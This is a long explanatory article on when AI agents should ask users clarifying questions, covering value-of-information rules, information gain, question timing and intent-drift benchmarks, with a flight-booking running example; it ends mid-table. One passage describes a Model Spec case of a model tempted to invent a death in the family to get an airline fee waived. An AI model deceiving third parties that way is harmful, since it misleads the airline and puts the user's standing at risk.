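6. If the best question comes out above zero, the agent asks it and returns to step 2 with the real answer. If not, or if it has used up its allowance of questions, it takes the best action.

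To compare five questions with two possible answers each, the agent has to make ten re-estimates before it asks anything, so the method uses a lot of computation. The researchers also set the utilities and the penalty for asking a question themselves.

They tested it in four domains. In one guessing game, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess scored 1. In another, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases from records of real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis scored 10. In the flight task, the model saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. For online shopping, the team removed details from product requests and scored each purchase between 0 and 1 for how well it matched the original request.

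The comparison included agents that asked a fixed number of questions and agents that asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several settings of each, so the table shows the best of them for each task and question penalty. The scores are for GPT-4.1, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. The two guessing games share one score, equal to the total for ten animal games plus one diagnosis.

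| Task | Cost per question | No questions | Best fixed number | Best threshold | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing games | 0.01 | 0.70 | 14.40 | 11.49 | 14.14 |
| Guessing games | 0.05 | 0.70 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

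The method clearly beat tuned thresholds in the guessing games and on flights. In shopping, the task most like a real agent's work, it did no better than a good threshold. With the higher penalty per question, the best policy there was to ask nothing. When the penalty was close to zero, asking a fixed 20 questions about each animal and 10 about each disease scored slightly higher than the method.

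The team's second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse when the penalty for each question was high. On the guessing games, its lead over the best tuned alternative grew from 0.34 at a penalty of 0.01 to 1.36 at 0.05, but at 0.10 it was 0.90 behind. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate estimates, this rule should never do worse on average than acting at once, because the agent asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The model's estimates of how much its questions would help must therefore have been too high.

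Dong and colleagues also describe two games in which the value-of-information agent adjusted how many questions it asked to the stakes. In the diagnosis game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions with 90% confidence in the wrong disease, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and got it right. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the correct answer, nine questions before the threshold agent. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash also asked fewer questions about animals with the value-of-information rule than with a 90% threshold (4.2 compared with 11.3). But GPT-4.1 asked more (11.5 compared with 8.5), so the animal game isn't typical of both models. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may give better estimates.

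The method has no threshold to tune, but somebody still has to decide that a diagnosis is worth ten animals and a question 0.05. For the flight agent, choosing such numbers might be as hard as choosing a threshold. But the numbers have a meaning that a user or company can argue about, and the same numbers can be used for many requests.

### Choosing questions by information gain alone

An agent can avoid utilities altogether by choosing the question it expects to remove the most uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$, and a question's expected information gain is how much its answer should lower the entropy on average.

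In the flight example, the agent's 70/30 belief about the hour has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the agent also has no idea whether the user wants a window or an aisle seat, that 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, so information gain favours asking about the seat. But if the wrong seat is a loss of 0.5 to the user, knowing the seat preference is worth 0.25, while knowing the hour of a non-refundable flight is worth 9. Ask-F1 also ignores this difference because it weights all gaps equally.

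Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. After each tool result, the small model decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward in training depends on how much better it can predict the user's true goal, $G$, after the question $Q$ and answer $A$ than from the earlier history, $x$, alone:

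$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right],$$

where $L$ is the length of the goal in tokens. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting question can earn less than zero. To stop the model from profiting from vague questions, the simulated user in training revealed details only in reply to specific and relevant ones.

The question-asking model was trained on retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It raised the average success rate across five agents, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B, from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. Qwen3-8B, a larger model used in the same role without this training, asked 2.6 questions per task, and the average success rate was 23.0%.

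Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose from 24.5% to 29.9%. On 50 tasks, that is fewer than three extra successes per agent, so the estimate is rough. The agents' ability also limited the possible gain. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success was 15.4% without questions, 17.8% with the trained questioner and only 18% when the agent received the full request at the start.

When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions an agent could ask, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%. It then levelled off or fell as further questions filled the context with material the agent didn't need.

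Neither team compared the two approaches directly. Information gain is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate how bad a wrong booking would be. It works well for choosing between questions about equally serious gaps, or for tasks where any error means failure, as in τ-Bench. It's a poor guide to whether an agent should ask before spending money, because it leaves out the size of the possible loss.

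### Looking before planning

Looking can reveal the user's preferences, and it can also show an agent that it is wrong about how its tools behave. The agent might assume, for example, that a search shows departure times in local time, or that a "hold" button reserves a seat. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* introduces InfoSeeker, a system that tests such assumptions before it plans. In each round, the model takes a few exploratory actions, summarises what they revealed, writes a plan for the task and carries it out. If the plan fails, the next round begins with new tests.

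Its developers built simulated tasks in which the environment behaves differently from what the model predicts. For instance, a robot arm always lands slightly off target, or the command "left" moves a robot right. The table compares the method's success rates within 100 steps, in percent, with those of the best of four other planning methods.

| Altered task | Gemini Flash 2.0: InfoSeeker | Gemini Flash 2.0: best other | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other |
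|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated robot arm | 80 | 6 | 22 | 12 |
| Reversed controls | 46 | 18 | 44 | 8 |
| Paint in a dirty container | 80 | 60 | 78 | 76 |
| Mislabelled paint | 14 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 62 | 22 | 34 | 20 |
| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 34 | 36 | 26 | 50 |

InfoSeeker did much better than the other planners when one hidden fault caused the failures and a simple test could reveal it. The size of the gain depended heavily on the model, and InfoSeeker fell behind when there were several stacks of blocks. Merely warning the other planners that the environment might be unreliable helped little. With a single stack, the best of them reached 28% with the warning, while InfoSeeker reached 62%.

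On TravelPlanner, a more realistic benchmark in which agents gather information and draw up itineraries, InfoSeeker led only narrowly, with 6.11% against 5.56%. It did try to find out whether "Washington" meant the state or the capital, an ambiguity the other methods missed.

InfoSeeker looks in every round without calculating whether looking is worthwhile. This is sensible when looking takes little effort and the agent's assumptions are doubtful. But its exploratory actions can also change the environment. That does no harm in a simulator, but outside one, an agent should limit such tests to actions that only read information or that it can fully undo. For example, a flight agent can test a search tool with a route whose answer it already knows, but it shouldn't test the booking tool by buying a ticket.

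### Where the calculation goes wrong

Overconfidence causes the most obvious harm. Suppose the flight agent states 97% confidence in the morning flight when its evidence supports only 70%. It values the answer at $0.03 \times 30 = 0.9$, less than the 1 it would lose by asking, so it buys the non-refundable ticket without asking. It expects a payoff of 9.1, but the average payoff will be 1. Dong and colleagues found that the models' beliefs were fairly accurate for animals and less so for diseases, where a mistake does more harm. Matsnev's agents were overconfident in every setting.

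Rough estimates are often enough when nobody has written down the utilities, because they often lead to the same choice as exact values. If an agent is 70% confident that it has the right flight and asking the user loses 1 point, asking is better whenever the wrong flight is more than about 3.3 points worse than the right one. Valuing the wrong flight at −20 or −10 makes no difference to that choice. Exact values matter only when the options are close in value, and then a wrong choice loses little. Missing a consequence is more serious. If nobody has told the agent that a late arrival would lose the user a contract, fine adjustments to the ticket's value won't make up for the omission.

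An agent following this rule also considers only one question at a time. Suppose the user needs the evening flight only if Friday's lunch is still on and is in Edinburgh, and each of these has an even chance. The right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so booking the morning flight now is worth 7.5. If the agent first checks whether the lunch is still on, half the time it learns that the lunch is off and the morning flight is right, which is worth 10. The other half of the time the choice becomes a toss-up, worth 5. The average is still 7.5, so the check appears worthless and the agent skips it. But checking where the lunch is would then settle the toss-up. Even after subtracting 0.2 for each check made, the two together would gain about 2.2 on average. A harness can avoid this mistake by having the agent read all the sources that are quick to check before it calculates anything.

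Finally, a real user may not be able to answer, perhaps because they don't know yet when Friday's meeting ends. The simulated user in step 3 of the algorithm always has a preference to report. If there is a 60% chance of a useful answer, asking about the non-refundable flight is still worthwhile, with an expected gain of $0.6 \times 9 - 1 = 4.4$. If the user says "I don't know", asking again probably isn't worthwhile, and the agent should look elsewhere or choose an action that leaves both flights possible.

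### When to stop or hand over

With a non-refundable ticket, booking is better than not booking only if the agent is more than two-thirds sure of the flight. At 60% the expected value of booking is −2, so if the user is unreachable and the calendar is empty, the agent should not book. It should still send the user the two departures, their prices and the open question, so they can finish the booking in a minute. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GLM-5.3 often stopped without even asking a question.

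An agent may also have to stop because the next step is not its decision to make, even if it is sure of the answer. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several such cases from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one, the user wants the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay, rather than invent a death in the family. In another, the model may pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the supplier's bank details change, because the permission was given for ordinary invoices and new bank details are a common sign of fraud.

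### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to the blogger thezvi, who quotes and summarises the new text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model given an ambiguous request should try to satisfy every reading, seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It may help a user think a choice through, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

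In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and their old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should find a restaurant and then ask whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking. The value-of-information rule would also favour asking, since the question takes seconds and an allergic reaction could be very serious. As thezvi objects, though, many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about hard cases. An agent's everyday decisions are much more like making a guess about a partly refundable ticket with 70% confidence.

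For a business trip to London, the Spec has the model agree on limits, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, before it books anything. The model must then stay within those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user better. Agreeing on them at the start settles many later questions, but agents rarely ask about constraints of this kind.

OpenAI gives developers more practical rules for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop to ask only if it is blocked, the scope of the task changes substantially or the user has to make a decision. It should also check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions. Developers can add a tool that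 lets the model ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, so asking delays the task less.

These rules replace the calculation with a few yes-or-no tests. The tests don't depend on how confident the agent is, so it would check before buying a non-refundable ticket even at 99% confidence, where the formula would have it buy. Because models often overstate their confidence, the simpler rules are probably safer for expensive actions. The two approaches mostly agree on cheap, reversible ones. However, the guidance describes what OpenAI wants, and the company acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

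### Recording an assumption

An assumption is safe only if the user can find and correct it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a Model Spec example in which a user compares job offers. The model may rely on a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the user that it is doing so and lets them change it.

A useful record of a booking includes what the agent assumed, its evidence, what it did, and how and by when the user can change the booking. The flight agent might write: "I chose the 07:30 because your calendar has a London meeting at 11:00. You can switch to the 18:40 free of charge until 6 pm today." The reason lets the user spot an error that the flight time alone wouldn't reveal, such as an outdated meeting time.

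The agent should put this at the top of its message, since a user who has to search a long report for it may miss the deadline. It should also keep the assumption in its context, marked as its own guess. Otherwise, a few steps later, it may mistake "the user wants the 07:30" for an instruction and book a taxi and a hotel to match.

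## When to ask and what to ask

The value-of-information rule compares asking now with acting now. An agent can also ask later, but an answer that would be very useful at the start of a task can be almost useless near the end.

### Why an answer loses value

Suppose the flight agent is arranging the whole trip and assumes the user wants the 07:30. It books an early taxi, chooses a hotel and accepts a lunch invitation in London. If the user then says they meant the evening flight, the agent has to undo all of this. Whether the user wants a window or aisle seat would affect only one action, so the agent could safely find out much later.

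Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a bound. They divide missing information into kinds, such as the goal or the source of some data. For each kind $d$, the commitment $C_d(t)$ is the share of the actions up to time $t$ that depend on it. The value of learning the missing fact at time $t$ is then at most

$$\text{VOI}_d(t) \leq \text{VOI}_d(0)\,(1 - C_d(t)).$$

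If the answer was worth 9 at the start and six of the agent's ten actions so far depend on it, the answer is now worth at most 3.6. Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to rise quickly for the goal, because it affects nearly every action, and more slowly for a missing data source, which affects only the steps that use the data.

The bound treats all actions as equally important and assumes that the agent can't undo any of them. If the six actions are drafts that the agent can rewrite in seconds, the answer is still mostly useful and the bound is too strict. If the agent runs nine searches that suit either flight and then buys a non-refundable ticket, commitment is only 0.1, but the answer is nearly useless. An agent will do better if it looks ahead for the first action that depends on the missing fact and is hard to undo.

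### Supplying the answer at fixed times

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of when an agent receives missing information. They used 84 task variants with information removed from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). They stopped the agents from asking questions and inserted the missing fact as a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model usually took with full instructions. For comparison, some runs had full instructions and others never received the fact.

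The experiment consisted of more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2. In the table, a case is one task variant paired with one model, and each score is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing fact | Cases | Full instructions | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
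| MCP-Atlas: goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, models that learned the goal 10% of the way through a run did almost as well as when they had it from the start, while learning it at 70% was no better than never learning it. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the models produced JSON, a format for programs, unless told otherwise. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format. These runs lasted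 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came after the first or second action.

Answers about missing inputs, such as which database to use, lost value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can often find the right source on its own. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information stays useful until about halfway through a task. But the score at halfway was 0.36, compared with 0.33 for no answer, a difference of about one case in 28. The drop in the goal score between 10% and 30% is larger, from 14 successes to 9, but is based on only 18 cases.

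Their results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict their further claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Even at the 90% point, agents that learned a missing constraint scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never did, and late information about goals and inputs also helped. One reason for caution is that some of these repairs normally took a single action, so all five times for giving the answer were the same moment. The clearest sign of harm is on MCP-Atlas, where agents that received a missing input at 90% scored 0.25, about two cases below the score with no answer. An agent that notices a gap late should therefore still ask when the answer could change what it does next.

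Late answers also waste work. Success rates on TheAgentCompany were too low to show much about timing, but the share of actions taken before the answer that didn't appear in runs with full instructions rose from 0% when the answer came at the 10% mark to 21.7% when it came at the 90% mark. Some of those actions may still have given the agent useful information.

### Asking while there is other work to do

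An agent that asks early may ask for something it could have found itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that whether to ask early depends on whether the agent has other work to do. In the paper's model, an agent can spend each period searching for the missing fact or doing work that doesn't depend on it. The user is only sometimes available, and both questions and delays carry a penalty.

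In one example, a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer and the user is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first. If it has one unit of other work left, it should ask immediately, then do that work while the user answers, or search if the user is unavailable. Asking first raises the chance that the user has to answer from 50% to 75%, but the task finishes sooner. If the search succeeds, the agent can withdraw the question, which reduces the burden on the user.

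When several agents share one user, a question from one agent can delay the answer another needs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Wang and colleagues show that the most urgent question shouldn't always go first, because the agent that asked it may be able to find the answer alone. In their simulations, a policy that accounted for the delays questions cause other agents lowered total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. However, their model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent knows how likely a search is to succeed.

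### When agents choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions at any time. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. On MCP-Atlas, goal information had lost most of its value well before then. But on TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, so these sessions don't show how much the delay mattered.

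These rates also vary with the test setup. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the task variants for the timing experiment, tested the same three models on TheAgentCompany with a somewhat different setup. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The researchers' system, REVOIR, estimates the value of each question, allowing for the chance that the user will correct the result afterwards. In household planning, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often estimated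 that a question would add no value. Relying on corrections works well when little depends on the first attempt.

### Telling the agent that questions are costly

Pu and colleagues tested whether a short description of the user changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions on MCP-Atlas. One prompt described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The agent's score is the average share of intermediate checks it passed, and it scored 39.3% when it could not ask questions.

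| User described in the prompt | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked less than half as many questions of the executive as of the supervisor, and it mostly kept the useful ones. Compared with no description, the agent asked 80 more questions with the supervisor prompt but gained only 2.3 points. With the executive prompt, it asked 62 fewer questions and lost 6.6 points, so that prompt also suppressed some questions that would have helped. A plain instruction can therefore make an agent roughly account for the value of the user's time, but a developer has to check that it doesn't discourage too many useful questions. The test used one model and a simulated user who always replied.

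### How questions go wrong

Pu and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for faults in runs where the agent asked questions. The most common fault was a poorly written question, usually one that asked for several things at once, which the judge flagged in 45% of these runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 97% with GPT-5.2. It also flagged GPT-5.2 for misinterpreting the reply in 30% of runs. The judge may have flagged too many questions, since asking still raised GPT-5.2's success rate on MCP-Atlas from 42% to 74%. It flagged bad timing in at most 4% of runs, but it may have missed some cases because a late question is harder to spot than a confusing one.

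Deciding to ask and writing a good question seem to be partly separate skills. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a model trained with a separate reward for each. When trained without the reward for deciding to ask, the model missed many more ambiguous requests. When trained without the reward for useful questions, it still recognized most of the requests it should ask about, but its final answers were worse. In some failures, the model wrote a question and then answered it itself, without waiting for the user.

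### Questions that users can answer

A useful question must ask for information that the user has and that affects the result. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both requirements using bug reports. They removed different kinds of information from the reports and gave 700 shortened versions to a coding agent. Its success rate was 43.8% with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

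To estimate which kinds of information mattered most, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method adds the pieces of information in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the predicted success rate. Suppose the predicted rate is 20% with no extra information, 36% with the error message, 24% with the software version and 48% with both. The error message adds 16 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20 points. The version adds 4 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its value is 8. The two values add up to the full 28-point gain.

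In the study, error information had the highest average value (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098). A description of the expected behaviour scored 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is a rough guide. Error messages plausibly help more because they often point to the faulty part of the program.

The team then compared questions whose answers appeared in the full report with those whose answers didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask users for something they could see, copy or do. For instance, they asked users to share an error log, give a version number or run a command. They also asked for precise values and small pieces of information. A user can answer "Which Python version?", for example, but "What is the optimal version?" asks them to solve part of the problem. The full report is only a stand-in for what the user knows, because a real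 user may know more than they wrote or have forgotten some of it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model based on Qwen3 8B that asks all its questions before the coding agent starts. Training rewarded questions that were answerable, relevant, varied and not already answered in the report. On 250 new tasks, the agent succeeded in 22.4% without questions, 35.6% with questions from GPT-5 and 36.8% with questions from CLARITI. The last two results differ by only three tasks, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5, an average of 3.0 per task compared with 5.1.

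About 26.4% of CLARITI's questions were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's, but only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable. When the researchers removed the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano asked a similar share of answerable questions and reached 29.6%.

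For the flight agent, "What time is your first meeting in London?" is a better question than "How much slack should I leave on arrival?" The user can look up the meeting time, and the agent can work out how much slack to leave.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements.

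For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users objected to or corrected the result after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues note that the 3% figure is much lower than Anthropic's. The developers in their sample may work differently from other users, and the two teams may have counted different kinds of stops.

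Users made corrections in nearly half of all turns, but many were only reporting that the code had failed, so a question might not have helped in those cases. Still, a wrong assumption can affect a lot of work before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Neither company nor academic data shows how often the agents asked at the right moment.

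### Timing the question about the flight

An agent can set a deadline for each question by working backwards from the action that needs the answer:

1. For each gap that matters, find the first action that depends on it and is hard to undo. If the gap affects the whole plan, this may be the first substantial step.
2. Subtract the time the user usually takes to reply. The result is the latest time to ask without having to wait.
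3. Before then, make any quick checks that could answer the question or reveal the options.
4. Ask one short question with options the user can choose from, and state any assumptions.
5. While waiting, do work that is useful whatever the answer, and withdraw the question if another source settles it completely.
6. If no reply comes in time, decide again whether to wait, assume an answer or stop. If a new gap appears late, ask before taking the next action that depends on it.

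Suppose a user tells an agent to "book the Friday flight to London", and the agent needs the user to answer a question before it pays. The search takes one minute, and checking the baggage rules and entering the passenger's details takes another four, so the agent could pay at minute five. If the user usually replies within three minutes, the agent should ask by minute two.

At minute one, once the search has returned flights and prices, the agent can ask, "Which flight should I book and pay for, the 07:30 at £140 or the 18:40 at £95? Both are one-way and non-refundable." By choosing, the user decides the departure time and fare and gives permission to pay. They can also object if they need a return ticket.

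The reply should arrive at minute four, while the agent is still entering details. If the last morning seat has a 5% chance of selling each minute, the probability that it is still available at minute five is $0.95^4$, or about 0.81. An agent that waited until minute five to ask would pay at minute eight, when the probability is $0.95^7$, or about 0.70.

The agent can also read the calendar while it waits. An 11:00 meeting in London would suggest that the user needs the morning flight, but it wouldn't give the agent permission to spend £140, so the agent should still wait for an answer. If the user hasn't replied by minute five, the agent can place a hold on the seat, provided the airline offers free holds. If the airline doesn't, the agent should not buy the ticket, and should tell the user that the morning flight has only one seat left.

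## Keeping track of what the user wants now

After answering the agent's questions, a user may still add a detail, change one or ask for something else. The earlier messages stay in the agent's context even when they no longer describe what the user wants. Intent drift is the failure in which requirements the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect what the agent does.

### Revealing, revising and switching

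Tack and colleagues distinguish between a user revealing a detail, revising one and switching tasks. After a switch, some details carry over. If someone has been looking for a flight to London and now asks for a hotel, the city still matters but the preferred departure time may not.

An agent can handle all three with a list of active requirements. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, write the list as a set $G$ and define three edits:

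$$\text{Add}(g):\ G \cup \{g\}$$
$$\text{Delete}(g):\ G \setminus \{g\}$$
$$\text{Replace}(g, g'):\ (G \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

When the user reveals a requirement, the agent adds it to its list of what the user wants. If the user revises a requirement, the agent replaces the old version, and if the user withdraws one without replacing it, the agent deletes it. When the user switches tasks, the agent removes the old task and the details that belong only to it, adds the new task, and keeps the details that both tasks share.

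The agent also makes choices of its own that depend on these requirements. Suppose it is planning a trip from Edinburgh and has not yet booked anything:

| Turn | The user writes | Edit | Active requirements afterwards | The agent's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Book the Friday flight to London." | Add | Flight, Friday, London | None yet |
| 2 | "The morning one. I also need a hotel that night, under £150." | Add | Flight, Friday morning, London, hotel on Friday night under £150 | The 07:30 flight, a hotel in Southwark |
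| 3 | "And a window seat." | Add | The same, plus a window seat | The 07:30 flight, seat 12A, the Southwark hotel |
| 4 | "Make it Paris instead." | Replace | Flight, Friday morning, Paris, window seat, hotel on Friday night under £150 | None: all three depended on London |
| 5 | "Forget the window seat." | Delete | Flight, Friday morning, Paris, hotel on Friday night under £150 | A morning flight to Paris |
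| 6 | "Leave the flight for now and just book the hotel." | Switch | Hotel in Paris on Friday night under £150 | A new hotel search |

In turn 4 the user changes the destination from London to Paris but doesn't mention the hotel. An agent that only replaces "London" with "Paris" in its list will still have the Southwark hotel in its notes, and in turn 6 it may book a room in the wrong country. To prevent this, the agent has to record which requirements each choice depends on. Changing a plan, as the agent does here, is easier than handling a change that arrives after it has paid.

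It is less clear whether the £150 limit still applies, because the user set it for London and may accept a different price in Paris. The agent should keep the limit, since the user hasn't withdrawn it, but should tell the user it is doing so.

### Conversations that end in the original request

Early research concentrated on users who reveal what they want over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave 15 models one piece per turn. Average performance fell from 90% with the complete instructions to 65% with the pieces, although both contained the same information. The models often guessed missing details, offered a full solution too early and kept relying on it after learning more.

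Tack and colleagues added revisions and switches, and they built each conversation backwards from an ordinary benchmark problem. Suppose the original request is to find a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model extracts the task (find a restaurant) and its details (vegan, Brooklyn).
2. It invents earlier values for the user to correct, such as New York instead of Brooklyn, and earlier tasks that share some of the details.
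3. A program spreads the events over several turns. Each invented value has to appear before its correction, and by the last turn the user must want exactly what the original request asked for.
4. Templates turn each event into a message that mentions only what is new, with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that".

In the main experiment, each conversation had up to seven turns, with two events of each type. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the nine models on the original request and at the end of the changing conversation.

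| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |

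The test used only 50 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified, so GPT 5.5's drop there is three tasks. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They spent nearly all of these calls searching and reading files, and fewer than 4% running or editing code. The zeros therefore don't mean that an agent misunderstood every request. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200 because they reached 100 too easily, so the software scores are not a fair ranking of how well the models follow changes.

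In maths, switches lowered scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96% after two reveals, 97% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. But in web search, reveals lowered its score the most, from 65% to 46%. An agent that starts searching with only some of the clues may collect a lot of material about the wrong thing.

Conversation length alone does not seem to explain the losses in maths. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-turn conversations with one event of each type. It scored 87.5% when Tack and colleagues lengthened these to seven turns by repeating messages, but 82.0% in seven-turn conversations with two events of each type. When asked to state the user's current intent after each turn, GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches. Turning on its reasoning mode did not improve its maths score.

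### Replaced and withdrawn requirements

Zhang and colleagues built the IntentFlux benchmark to test intent drift more directly. They added two kinds of obsolete information to ordinary tasks: values that the user later replaces, and extra constraints that the user later withdraws. They kept an extra constraint only if following it would make the agent fail the task. After the last change, the simulated user asked for the answer without repeating the final request.

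The main test had 125 tasks, including programming, maths, database queries and summaries. The table shows the percentage of tasks that earned full marks. Harder conversations contained more outdated information.

| Model | Final request in one message | Easy | Medium | Hard | Drop in hard condition (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
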